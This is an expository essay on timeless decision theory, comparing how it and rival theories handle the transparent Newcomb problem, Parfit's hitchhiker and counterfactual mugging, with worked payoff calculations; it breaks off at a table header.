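# Timeless decision theory and the transparent Newcomb problem

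## The transparent Newcomb problem and what counts as getting it right

Decision theory studies how an agent with certain beliefs and goals ought to choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2009 and 2010. Its central rule is that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs. Yudkowsky had in mind problems in which somebody has forecast the agent's choice and acted on the forecast. The transparent Newcomb problem is a difficult case of this kind because the agent sees what the forecaster did before it chooses. Yudkowsky and his readers have given differing accounts of how TDT treats this observation. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, also from 2009, avoids the difficulty by never updating the agent's probabilities on what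 it sees.

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the original problem in a 1969 paper. A reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The small box holds $1,000 in plain view. The big box is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the big box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). The predictor put the million in the big box if she expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if she expected the agent to two-box. She has since gone away, and the agent can no longer change the contents. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) specifies that 99% of her past predictions were correct.

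The two standard theories disagree here. Both multiply the value of each outcome by a probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Let p be the probability that the big box is already full. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes.

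Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news to learn I had performed. It weights each outcome by its probability given the act. If I one-box, the predictor very probably foresaw it, and the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If I two-box, the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So EDT recommends one-boxing.

Suppose the big box is transparent and the agent sees the million inside. The CDT calculation is unchanged except that p, the probability that the box is full, is now 1. Two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing brings $1,000,000, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. The EDT calculation changes more, because the agent already knows the box is full and its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. The probability of a full box is 1 on either act, so EDT gives the same figures and the same recommendation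 as CDT. Both theories also recommend taking both boxes when the agent sees that the big box is empty, since $1,000 is better than nothing.

The predictor can foresee this, and she will usually leave the big box empty for such agents. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that followers of both theories therefore tend to end up poor. This weakens a familiar argument for EDT, the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" that one-boxers direct at two-boxers in the original problem. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* treats this as the main significance of the case, because people who take the taunt seriously cannot accept EDT if its followers also end up poor.

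EDT's pair of verdicts is also odd because an EDT agent facing the opaque box knows that it would take both boxes whether it saw a million dollars inside or nothing, yet it leaves the $1,000 behind as long as the lid stays shut. Greene cites a principle from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve that forbids this. Under the principle, if an agent can infer that it would regard one option as best given full information, whatever that information turned out to be, it should choose that option now. Combined with the demand that the contents be causally independent of the act, the principle requires only that the agent take the same number of boxes in both versions of the problem, whether that is one or two.

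### Two rules for filling the box

The instruction "fill the big box if the agent will one-box" works when the box is opaque, but breaks down when the agent can see inside, because the contents may then influence the choice the predictor is trying to forecast. A policy is a complete plan that gives an act for each thing the agent might see. Dawn Drescher's *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* lists four policies. An agent can always one-box or always two-box, whatever the box contains. A "conformist" one-boxes on seeing a full box and two-boxes on seeing an empty one, and a "rebel" does the reverse. Whatever the predictor forecasts about a conformist comes true, so the instruction doesn't determine whether to fill the box, while any forecast about a rebel turns out false. The predictor needs a rule based on what the agent would do on seeing particular contents.

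In Gary Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the world and simulates the agent from it. Drescher observes that the opaque lid in the original problem keeps the agent from learning how the simulation came out, so the simulation never has to predict its own result. In the transparent version, the predictor avoids that regress by having the simulation tentatively presume that the big box is full. The predictor then fills the real box if the simulated agent takes only the big box, and leaves it empty if the simulated agent takes both. Under this "full-case rule", the predictor fills the big box if she expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full, regardless of what the agent would do on seeing it empty.

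The both-cases rule is stricter, because the predictor fills the big box only if she expects the agent to one-box whether it sees the box full or empty. Yudkowsky used this rule, with a 1% chance of error, in a July 2009 post and attributed the problem to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). The attribution is only partly right, since the book's basic transparent version has the same full-case rule as the talk. But the book also contains a variant with two simulations. Drescher argues that an agent who finds the big box empty in this variant should still leave the $1,000, because being disposed to leave it would have gained the agent a larger reward if a random event had gone the other way. Yudkowsky probably had this variant in mind.

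The basic situation is older than either rule. In a 1978 paper that became a standard statement of CDT, Allan Gibbard and William Harper had the subject open the opaque box and see what it held before deciding whether to take the thousand dollars as well.

Under both rules, the predictor must have some chance of error for every part of the problem to make sense. A flawless predictor would never show a full box to an agent who would respond by taking both boxes, so what that agent gains by taking both would be a question about a situation that cannot arise.

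### What each policy earns

Suppose the predictor always judges the agent's policy correctly, but an accident reverses its decision 1% of the time, filling a box that should be empty or emptying one that should be full. The conformist one-boxes when he sees a full box, so under the full-case rule the predictor decides to fill it. He then finds the million 99% of the time and takes only that box. The other 1% of the time, he finds the big box empty and takes both, which gives him $1,000. His average is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The other entries are calculated the same way.

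Average winnings by policy, with a 1% chance of a reversed verdict (own calculation):

| If the big box is full | If the big box is empty | Full-case rule | Both-cases rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 | $10,010 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Followers of CDT and EDT, in the bottom row, average $11,000 under either rule. Under the full-case rule the conformist does best, but beats the unconditional one-boxer by only $10 on average, by taking the extra $1,000 in the one case in a hundred when the box is empty. Under the both-cases rule, being disposed to take that $1,000 usually loses the conformist the million, and only an agent who would take an empty box and leave the $1,000 can regularly get the million.

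So a claim about which agents win at "the transparent Newcomb problem" can be true under one rule and false under the other. The rules differ in the second row. An agent that one-boxes when the box is full, as TDT is supposed to do, must still decide what to do when it is empty.

### Whether taking both boxes is a mistake

The table compares policies, not the acts open to someone who already sees the million dollars. For that person, two-boxing brings $1,000 more in every row. Whether the two-boxer has made a mistake depends on whether we judge rationality by comparing policies or acts, and philosophers disagree about this.

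Yudkowsky and Soares use the first, judging an agent by the utility one would expect it to attain on average if it faced the dilemma repeatedly. Defenders of CDT usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational person should not feel refuted by a rigged game. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that somebody can rig a game in favor of any theory. For example, a predictor could pay only followers of "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent will choose, not to how it arrives at the choice, so anyone can qualify for the million by predictably taking one box. The full-case rule passes this test as well, since it depends only on what the agent would do in front of a full box.

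Greene reaches a similar conclusion by treating decision theory as an experimental science, in which the experimenter changes an independent variable. If the variable is the act, and the experimenter holds fixed everything the act does not cause, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers whether the box is transparent or opaque. If the variable is the decision theory the agent employs, agents with a one-boxing theory tend to get a million dollars and the others a thousand. Greene thinks much of the disagreement arises because people run different experiments without noticing. He favors the second, but his description is useful even to someone who favors the first, because it shows that both sides calculate correctly. It also shows that one can prefer one-boxing without giving up causal reasoning, since the theory an agent employs has causal consequences through the predictor.

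Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He accepts that nearly all one-boxers leave the transparent problem with a million and that most two-boxers leave with $1,000. He still holds that two-boxing is rational, because it guarantees $1,000 more than one-boxing. In his view, irrational people sometimes do better, and this is one of those cases. In his blackmail example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. A person known to refuse would probably never have received the threat, but this person has received it, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Likewise, someone who can see that the big box is full no longer faces the possibility that it is empty.

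Schwarz also doubts that one-boxers do better in any sense that should worry a two-boxer. Two-boxers do better among people who see a full box, and also among people who see an empty one. One-boxers do better only if the comparison also counts which situations each kind of agent faces. He agrees that this wider comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime, but which agent does best still depends on the environment, since somebody might set out to punish followers of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory specifically.

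That last example is weak because it punishes a procedure rather than a choice, which is the kind of rigging that Yudkowsky and Soares exclude. Schwarz's blog post *Poor one-boxers* gives a better one. People receive an ordinary payment of $100 or $1,000 each day and then face a small Newcomb problem with an opaque box. Their choice affects the next day's payment, which they do not care about. On most days, followers of EDT one-box and have $200, while followers of CDT two-box and have $1,010. Here the two-boxers can taunt the one-boxers for being poorer, and the setup does not single out a theory for punishment. The example is a stronger objection to EDT than to Yudkowsky and Soares, though, because an agent who counted everything that depends on its way of choosing, including yesterday's choice, would presumably two-box and collect the larger payment.

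The first objection is the serious one, and the figures in the table don't refute it. A two-boxer can accept all eight and reply that they describe the advantages of having a certain character, when the question was what to do about the two boxes in front of him. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts. Gary Drescher thinks the agent should leave the $1,000 even when the million is visible, but he calls this conclusion "more shockingly counter-intuitive" than he could hope to establish in a short talk.

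The deadlock can be understood as a problem about keeping to a plan. Suppose a follower of CDT hears about the game before the predictor makes her forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in the original problem he would eagerly bind himself to one-boxing, because at that stage the binding causes the predictor to fill the box. The same holds for the transparent version. On the table's figures, a binding promise to one-box on a full box is worth $979,010 to him under the full-case rule. Once he sees the million, he would pay up to $1,000 to get out of the promise. His beliefs about the game have not been shown wrong and he wants money as much as before, but he now evaluates the plan from a different point.

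Several philosophers have argued that a rational agent can carry out such a plan without external binding. Greene groups together David Gauthier, Edward McClennen, Michael Bratman and Christopher Meacham, whose theories differ considerably but all make the rationality of an act depend on the success of some larger pattern it belongs to. For Gauthier the pattern is a disposition, which is rational if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any alternative. Someone who one-boxes after seeing a full box is then acting on the disposition that made a full box likely, and need not believe that he is influencing its contents.

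This explains one-boxing better for someone who planned ahead than for someone who did not. A person who first hears of the predictor while already looking at the million has made no plan or promise, so it is hard to see what he would be keeping to. Yudkowsky and Soares want him to one-box anyway, because on their theory an agent can adopt the best disposition on the spot, without an earlier commitment. He would have to act on the plan he would have made if he had considered the problem beforehand, using the probabilities he would have had then, which comes close to updateless decision theory. Schwarz's objection applies fully to him, since he never made the plan he would be following.

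## How timeless decision theory decides when it sees a full box

TDT starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which each node stands for some fact about the world and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Suppose somebody writes a letter, photocopies it, and sends one copy to Mars and another to Venus in sealed envelopes. A person who has not read the letter can find out what the Venus envelope contains by opening the Mars one, because both copies come from the same original. If she read the original before it went into the copier, opening the Mars envelope tells her nothing new about Venus. In general, once we know all the common causes of two events, and neither event causes the other, learning about one should tell us nothing more about the other. (This assumes that we have not observed any of their common effects.)

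In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a post from August 2009, Yudkowsky imagines one calculator on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. An observer can know the exact physical state of both machines and still not know what they will display, because she has not done the multiplication. When she learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she will conclude that the Venus calculator does too. But she already knew all the physical causes, so a graph containing only those causes would treat the two displays as independent. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown result of 123 × 456, with an arrow from it to each display.

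In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) makes the same point with bets. Two distant calculators are about to compute 678 × 987, and a trustworthy source says that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. Someone might happily pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the first calculator shows 669,186, but should not pay even ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if the first shows 669,186 and the second shows 669,168. If the displays were independent and both numbers equally likely, the second ticket would be worth $25. The extra node represents something the observer does not know, not a physical effect of arithmetic on the machines. Yudkowsky takes no position on whether computations exist in a realm of their own.

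An agent facing a predictor is in much the same position as this observer. It may know its own program and that the predictor has a copy, but not yet know what it will decide. Its act and the predictor's forecast are correlated even when the program is known, although neither causes the other. So the graph needs a node for the result of the decision computation, the "logical output", with arrows to both the act and the forecast. Yudkowsky gives this argument in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, an August 2009 reply to Gary Drescher, to answer the suspicion that TDT arrives at one-boxing only by assuming that choice and forecast are correlated.

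I think the argument succeeds for probabilities, because anyone predicting what agents and predictors will do needs the node. But it does not show that an agent should choose by imagining different values for the node. Yudkowsky accepts this in the 2010 paper, noting that one can analyze problems with such graphs and still reject TDT.

### The decision formula

The formula in the *Ingredients* post, in slightly tidied notation, tells the agent to choose the act A that maximizes

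Σ Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. Utility(O) measures how much the agent wants an outcome. "This computation" is the one now evaluating the formula. The box-arrow expresses a counterfactual, so the P term is the probability that O would come about if the computation had the result A. Whatever stands after the vertical bar is what the agent takes as given.

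To apply the formula, the agent first conditions on the starting state of its own computation, including its preferences. This matters in cases such as the smoking lesion, where a gene causes both a taste for cigarettes and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent that knows it likes cigarettes already has whatever evidence its tastes give about the gene. Deciding to smoke adds no further evidence, so a TDT agent that enjoys smoking will smoke.

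The agent then sets the logical output to A by "surgery", a technique from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It deletes the arrows that lead into the output's node and assigns the value directly. An example from Drescher shows what goes wrong without surgery. Suppose an agent choosing among several acts has worked out that the seventh is worth 7. It then considers the sixth, which is worth 6, and reasons that because it always picks the best act, the sixth must be worth at least 7 if it picks it. Surgery blocks this inference because the agent no longer treats its choice as evidence about the reasons that led to it.

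Finally, the agent recomputes everything downstream of the node. CDT also uses surgery, but on the physical act, so the forecast doesn't change. In TDT, the forecast is a descendant of the logical output, so it changes when the output does. With the opaque box, a TDT agent therefore calculates the same expected values as an EDT agent, but without treating its act as evidence about everything else that correlates with it.

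### Parfit's hitchhiker

Unlike the agent in the opaque problem, an agent looking at a full box knows what the predictor did, so TDT needs a rule for consequences of its output that the agent has already observed. Yudkowsky gives one in his reply to Drescher. If an agent knows something about these consequences, he writes, "you will recompute what they would have been if you'd had a different output."

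He illustrates the rule with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A selfish hitchhiker is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who reads people well will take him to the city only if the driver expects him to pay $100 on arrival. Nothing can enforce the payment, and refusing will have no repercussions. The driver picks him up. Should the hitchhiker pay once he is in the city?

A follower of CDT will refuse to pay, since paying costs $100 and cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. A follower of EDT will also refuse, because he knows he is safe and paying would not be evidence of anything he still cares about. A driver who predicts these refusals will leave both of them in the desert. The TDT agent reasons that the rescue depended on the driver's forecast, and that the forecast depended on his own logical output. If that output had been "refuse", the driver would have driven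 on.

Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker and the driver is right 99% of the time. If the output is "pay", he survives with probability 0.99 and hands over $100, for an expected value of 0.99 × $999,900 = $989,901. If the output is "refuse", he survives only when the driver misjudges him, for an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. So he pays, even though he has already been rescued and is in the city when he makes this calculation. If he held the rescue fixed, he would compare $999,900 with $1,000,000 and keep his $100.

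Yudkowsky needs no earlier promise or resolution to pay the driver. He says he would pay even if he had not known at the time that the driver was making a forecast, as long as he later has good reason to think the driver was predicting him and not just guessing. The same reasoning applies to someone who first hears of the predictor while already looking at the million. That person has no earlier plan to follow, but can still work out what would have happened if their decision computation had produced a different result.

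### The full box on two readings

The hitchhiker case has nearly the same structure as the transparent problem under the full-case rule. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing the million, and the $100 corresponds to the $1,000 in the small box. The driver predicts what the hitchhiker would do in the city, even if he never gets there, just as the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even if the agent never sees one.

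Yudkowsky's 2010 paper distinguishes an algorithm, which can take different inputs, from a computation, which is an algorithm with its inputs fixed. "Multiply by three" is an algorithm whose result depends on its input, and 3 × 5 is one of its computations. An agent's decision procedure is likewise an algorithm, and it may return "one-box" for a full box and "two-box" for an empty one. Under the full-case rule, the predictor needs only the result for a full box, and an agent who sees the million is carrying out the same computation. That computation's logical output is therefore the parent of both the agent's act and the predictor's forecast in the graph.

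Suppose the agent recomputes the contents, as Yudkowsky instructs. If it sets the output to "two-box", the predictor would have decided to leave the box empty, and the box would have been filled only by accident, which has a 1% chance. On the full-case figures in the earlier table, one-boxing then comes out more than $979,000 ahead, whatever the agent would do with an empty box, so the agent leaves the $1,000.

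If the agent conditions on the contents before comparing its acts, the full box becomes part of the "rest of universe" in the formula. The box is then full whatever the output, so the agent compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,001,000 for taking both, and takes both. On this reading, a TDT agent also wouldn't pay the driver, since the hitchhiker is as certain of his rescue as the agent is of the million.

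The notation allows the conditioning reading, since nothing in the formula excludes observed descendants from the terms after the bar. People who think in terms of probabilities also ordinarily condition on everything they know. The three-sentence summary of TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* mentions conditioning on the initial state of the computation but not how to treat consequences already seen. Yet in the same post Yudkowsky lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves if one sets up the graph correctly, which would be false on the conditioning reading.

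Drescher seems to have understood the theory as Yudkowsky did. In his answer to the reply, he restates TDT as the view that if an agent acted differently, everything causally downstream of its computation, wherever that computation runs, would change too. He makes no exception for things the agent has already observed.

The 2010 paper contains another reason to recompute. In it, Yudkowsky objects that a follower of CDT evaluates one-boxing by imagining that his own computation has one result and the predictor's copy of it has another, which is like imagining two working calculators that disagree about 678 × 987. The conditioning reading has the same fault. If the predictor runs a perfect simulation and never has an accident, a full box with two-boxing means that one computation gave two different answers. If accidents are possible, this combination is only improbable, but the agent would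 be treating it as certain.

Recomputing is also awkward, because the agent has to consider what would follow from an empty box while it can see the money. I don't find this very damaging, since every agent that weighs an act it will not perform imagines something false. The hitchhiker, for example, can easily imagine having been left behind.

Yudkowsky also argues in TDT's favor that an agent can test the theory's predictions by trying the other act once, out of curiosity. This argument is weaker in the transparent problem. Someone who tries two-boxing on the opaque problem will probably find the big box empty, as TDT predicted, but someone who sees a full box and tries two-boxing will leave with $1,001,000 every time. A defender of TDT can answer that people inclined to try this rarely see a full box, but Schwarz's two-boxer already accepts that. The test gives him no reason to think he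 would lose anything by taking the $1,000 now.

The instruction to recompute also leaves open whether the agent should first revise the 1% chance of an accident, since a full box is evidence about whether one happened. The box may be full because the predictor foresaw one-boxing, or because she foresaw two-boxing and an accident reversed her decision. If the agent originally thought itself equally likely to one-box or two-box, the revised probability of an accident is still 1%. But if it was more than about 99% sure that it would two-box, an accident becomes the likelier explanation. If an accident happened, two-boxing would have led to a full box and one-boxing to an empty one, so this agent takes both boxes (own calculation). Yudkowsky does not address the point. An agent that keeps the original 1% one-boxes whatever it expected of itself, which is presumably what he wants.

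### What the 2010 paper leaves out

In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky discusses transparent boxes but does not apply TDT to them. He quotes Gibbard and Harper's version, in which 10,000 of a million subjects find the million dollars and only 100 of those also take the extra thousand. Gibbard and Harper think it absurd to pass up the thousand after seeing the million. Yudkowsky replies that any "reflectively consistent" theory, meaning one whose followers do not wish they had a different theory, would recommend passing it up. CDT fails this test, since its followers are willing to bind themselves in advance. TDT must therefore recommend passing up the thousand to meet Yudkowsky's own standard, but he does not derive that recommendation from the theory.

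The chapter on the decision procedure does not give the derivation either. Yudkowsky describes informally how the agent considers each possible output of its computation, evaluates how good the universe would be given that output, and returns the best one. In his worked example, experimenters offer an opaque box to Andy, a mind running on a computer, after copying and simulating him. Yudkowsky postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea that a choice should still look best to someone who has settled on it. The paper never gives the algorithm or a rule for an agent that has seen inside the box.

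Near the end of his paper, Yudkowsky discusses a transparent box from Martin Gardner, the *Scientific American* columnist. The box contains a slip of paper with a large number on it, and the agent wins the million if the number is prime. The predictor chose a prime only if she expected one-boxing. The agent can read the number but cannot tell whether it is prime, so it still doesn't know whether it will win the million. The recomputing and conditioning readings agree about this case.

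Yudkowsky's general argument for an agent of this kind also doesn't cover the full box. He argues that the agent does at least as well as any other on "decision-determined" problems, in which the outcome depends on what an agent decides and not on how it reaches the decision. But he adds that such a problem may refer only to decisions the agent definitely faces at some point. This restriction excludes both the full box and the hitchhiker case, though he could probably relax it without much trouble. Under the full-case rule, most two-boxers never face the decision that the predictor predicts, and a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay usually dies in the desert without having to decide. Yudkowsky does concede that the hitchhiker case is not purely decision-determined, but his reason is that how readily people blush may depend on how they reason.

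Yudkowsky thinks an agent who sees the million should take only the big box, and his reply to Drescher contains the step that gets a TDT agent to do so. He gave that step in a sentence explaining the formula, but by 2010 he had not built it into an algorithm. A programmer who worked from the formula alone and conditioned on everything the agent had seen could reasonably claim to have followed the formula, but would have built an agent that takes both boxes.

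## Seeing an empty box, and paying after a lost coin toss

The recomputing and conditioning readings of TDT disagree about a full box because its contents depend on the agent's output. When the agent has observed something that does not depend on its output, both readings give the same answer, which can be a costly one. The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post from March of that year on LessWrong, the web forum where Yudkowsky also published. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that it would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads and she is asking for the money. (Nesov made tails the losing side. The labels here follow Yudkowsky's version, in which heads loses.)

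Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the deal after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract that would fine it $1,000 for refusing. The predictor will never make another offer. Nesov also stipulates that, if quantum mechanics implies many worlds, the coin landed the same way in nearly all of them, so the agent can't be paying to enrich copies of itself in other worlds.

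A TDT agent refuses to pay. Its decision formula conditions on the computation's starting state, which includes the news that the coin landed heads. The agent then works out what would follow from setting its output to "pay" or "refuse". The predictor's forecast changes with the output, but it affects the agent's money only if the coin landed tails, which now has probability zero. Paying therefore yields −$100 and refusing yields $0.

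The recomputing rule that worked in Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't help here, because it applies only to consequences of the agent's output. The driver's decision to stop was a consequence of the output, but the coin would have landed heads whatever the output was. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky says that TDT leaves everything upstream of the output unchanged.

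Yudkowsky acknowledged the difficulty in July 2009, a month before he published the formula. In his version the predictor asks for $1,000 and the prize is $1,000,000. He thought the agent should obviously pay, since an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. "But I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'," he added. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, and then carry out that decision anyway. He could describe this informally but had no algorithm for it. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he wrote that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems with their updateless theory.

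TDT's refusal to pay is a defect by the standard Yudkowsky applies to CDT. A TDT agent that heard Nesov's deal before the toss would pay up to $4,950 to commit itself to paying, and if the coin landed heads, it would then pay up to $100 to undo that commitment.

### The case for paying

One of Nesov's readers suggests imagining the other outcome, in which the coin lands tails and the predictor says she would have handed over $10,000 had she not foreseen a refusal to pay. Anybody would then wish to be the sort of person who pays, and that sort of person pays when the coin lands heads.

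Another reader offers a more ordinary case. A prize company comes to your street with its last two tickets, one of which wins $10,000, and sells them for $100 each. You are out, so your neighbor Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people who replied thought you should pay him back. But the case differs from the predictor's deal because Bob is a friend who may do you another favor, and because he would presumably have given you the winnings without first predicting whether you would cover a loss.

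The simple case against paying is that after heads, someone who refuses has $100 more than someone who pays, and nothing makes up the difference. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem can at least point to the million they have, but the payer can argue only from the average over both outcomes of a toss that has already happened. Schwarz, who would take both boxes when he could see the million, would presumably reject that argument here too.

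TDT's position between these two is at least coherent. In front of a full box, the agent can say that if it had two-boxed, the box would probably have been empty. It can't say anything similar after heads, because if it refuses, it keeps its $100. Yudkowsky does not use this difference to defend TDT's refusal as correct, though someone could.

A further objection is that another predictor might reward people for refusing. One reader of Nesov's post imagines one who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the $100 request. With Nesov's stakes, paying is the better policy only if fewer than about a third of the predictors one might meet are of this kind (own calculation). The objection matters for an agent choosing a policy with no idea whom it will meet, but much less once the first predictor has appeared and proved trustworthy, since the agent has no comparable evidence that the other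 kind exists.

### Attempts to make TDT pay

In November 2010, readers were still unsure what TDT implied. The person who started the thread *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* thought that if TDT refused to pay, this would be a decisive argument for Dai's theory, and was puzzled that nobody seemed to be using that argument. Someone replied that TDT was "underspecified" and that Nesov thought it could be set up by hand to pay, while others were skeptical. Another participant found it strange that the passage of time could stop a "timeless" agent from benefiting from a good bet. But TDT is timeless only in that it treats an earlier forecast as a consequence of the agent's output, and the agent still updates its probabilities as evidence comes in.

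The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* also says that TDT's answer "seems undefined", and that Yudkowsky would pay if the offer were going to be repeated, to improve his chances in the next round. But Nesov's offer is not repeated, and Yudkowsky's remark about future offers was about what kind of agent one would want to become. TDT's answer is also defined once someone draws the graph with a coin that does not depend on the agent.

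Another LessWrong thread, *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition*, contains a better test of what TDT can do. The predictor tosses a coin and has the agent play a prisoner's dilemma against the version of itself that would have seen the other side. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent never exists, but the predictor knows what it would have chosen and pays the agent accordingly. One participant expected a TDT agent to defect, for the same reason that it refuses to pay in Nesov's counterfactual mugging, but then accepted a correction. The agent cooperates because its decision also determines what its counterfactual twin would choose, and therefore what the predictor forecasts and how much money the agent actually receives. An unreal branch can matter to a TDT agent when something in the real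 branch depends on it, but nothing does after the coin lands heads in counterfactual mugging.

Another comment in the thread makes the stronger claim that, with a suitable graph, a TDT agent will pay even in counterfactual mugging. When asked for the graph, the claim's defender conceded that it would represent what the agent cares about, including the tails branch, rather than what is real. The critic replied that Nesov's agent might care only about the real world, and that one can make any theory imitate another by changing what the agent wants. The defender thought a natural enough translation between the theories might still reveal something about how they are related, but did not supply one.

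The critic is right about this. The decision formula multiplies the value of the tails branch by a probability of zero. The $10,000 can count only if whoever draws the graph includes it as something the agent values despite knowing the money isn't there. That agent would pay, but it has different preferences from the agent in the problem.

Changing the order of events more plausibly leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Suppose the predictor explains the deal and asks for a binding answer before she reveals the toss. The coin still has even odds in the agent's calculation, so a TDT agent agrees to pay. If she announces heads before asking, the agent refuses. A theory can consistently give different answers in these two cases because only the second graph has a path from the coin, through the announcement, to the agent's computation. The answer depends on whether the agent knows the result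 when it decides, not on how long ago the predictor tossed the coin or made her forecast. In Nesov's problem the agent does know the result, so it still refuses.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers questioned whether the agent can be sure how the coin landed. If the predictor forecasts by simulating the agent, the agent she asks for money may be the simulated one, and the real coin may have landed tails. One reader calculated that, at Yudkowsky's stakes, an agent should pay if it thinks the chance that it is the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001. This assumes that a simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets, and that the predictor uses simulations detailed enough to be mistaken for the real agent, though she might forecast some other way. Where both assumptions hold, a TDT agent can pay without any change to the theory, because it does not know that it has lost the toss.

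### The empty box

Yudkowsky's July 2009 post credited the coin problem to Drescher's book. He later added a correction saying that Nesov had invented it independently, and that Drescher's problem was the transparent one with the both-cases rule. The two problems are easy to confuse, because an agent that finds the big box empty under the both-cases rule is in much the same position as one that has lost the toss.

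The full-case rule raises no such difficulty, because what the agent would do with an empty box doesn't affect whether the box is filled. On either reading of TDT, an agent that sees an empty box takes both boxes, since it gets $1,000 for taking both and nothing for taking one. If it also one-boxes when the box is full, it follows the conformist's policy, which earned the most in the table of average winnings.

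Under the both-cases rule, the box's contents depend on what the agent would do on seeing a full box and what it would do on seeing an empty one. This is already a difficulty for TDT. Yudkowsky says in the July post that the theory works only where other agents' decisions depend on a single thing, the agent's own choice in that particular case. An agent looking at an empty box has to assume something about what it would have done with a full one. If it would have one-boxed, then on the table's figures it should one-box now as well. If it would have two-boxed, it has already forfeited the million and should two-box now. A TDT agent that considers the two situations separately could therefore settle on one-boxing in both or two-boxing in both.

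Suppose the agent would one-box on a full box but sees an empty one. On the recomputing reading, with a fresh 1% chance of error, an output of "one-box" would have led the predictor to fill the box, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An output of "two-box" is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. The agent therefore takes only the empty box and gets nothing, leaving the $1,000 behind. If it conditions on the contents instead, it compares $0 with $1,000 and takes both boxes.

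### Predictor errors and coin tosses

The first of these calculations leaves out something the agent has learned. An agent that would one-box in both situations should have found a full box, so if it finds an empty one, there has been an accident. Like the result of a coin toss, the accident does not depend on the agent's choice.

Gary Drescher posted a puzzle of this kind in February 2010, in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*. A predictor uses an infallible simulator to forecast whether the agent will one-box on seeing the million. She also checks whether a distant digit of pi is zero, which the agent can only regard as 10% likely. She fills the box if exactly one of these is true, so a zero digit reverses her decision just as an accident would. The agent sees a full box. If it draws every logical inference it can, it concludes that two-boxing would make the digit zero, and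 it expects to leave with $1,001,000. Drescher thought this might be a serious flaw in TDT, since choosing boxes doesn't affect the digits of pi.

Yudkowsky replied that the agent should treat what it sees in the box as the joint effect of its decision and the digit. When it imagines deciding differently, it should hold the digit fixed and let the contents of the box change. He admitted that the rule looked somewhat ad hoc and that this part of the theory was unfinished.

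The same rule tells an agent facing an empty box to hold the accident fixed, but not how probable to consider it. In Pearl's standard method for counterfactuals, one first revises the probabilities of background factors in light of what one has observed, and only then performs the surgery. Let q be the agent's confidence, before it looks, that it would one-box on an empty box. Two histories lead to an empty box. Either the agent is a one-boxer and an accident reversed the verdict, which has probability 0.01 × q, or it is a two-boxer and there was no accident, which has probability 0.99 × (1 − q). Having seen the empty box, it should put the probability of an accident at

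e = 0.01q / (0.01q + 0.99(1 − q)).

The agent now holds e fixed and recomputes the contents. One-boxing is worth (1 − e) × $1,000,000, because the predictor would have filled the box unless an accident occurred. Two-boxing is worth (1 − e) × $1,000 + e × $1,000,000, because an accident would have filled a box the predictor meant to leave empty. One-boxing is worth more only if e is below 999/1,999, just under one half, which requires q to be below about 99%.

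Value of each choice on seeing an empty box, under the both-cases rule (own calculation):

| How the agent treats the empty box | One-box | Two-box |
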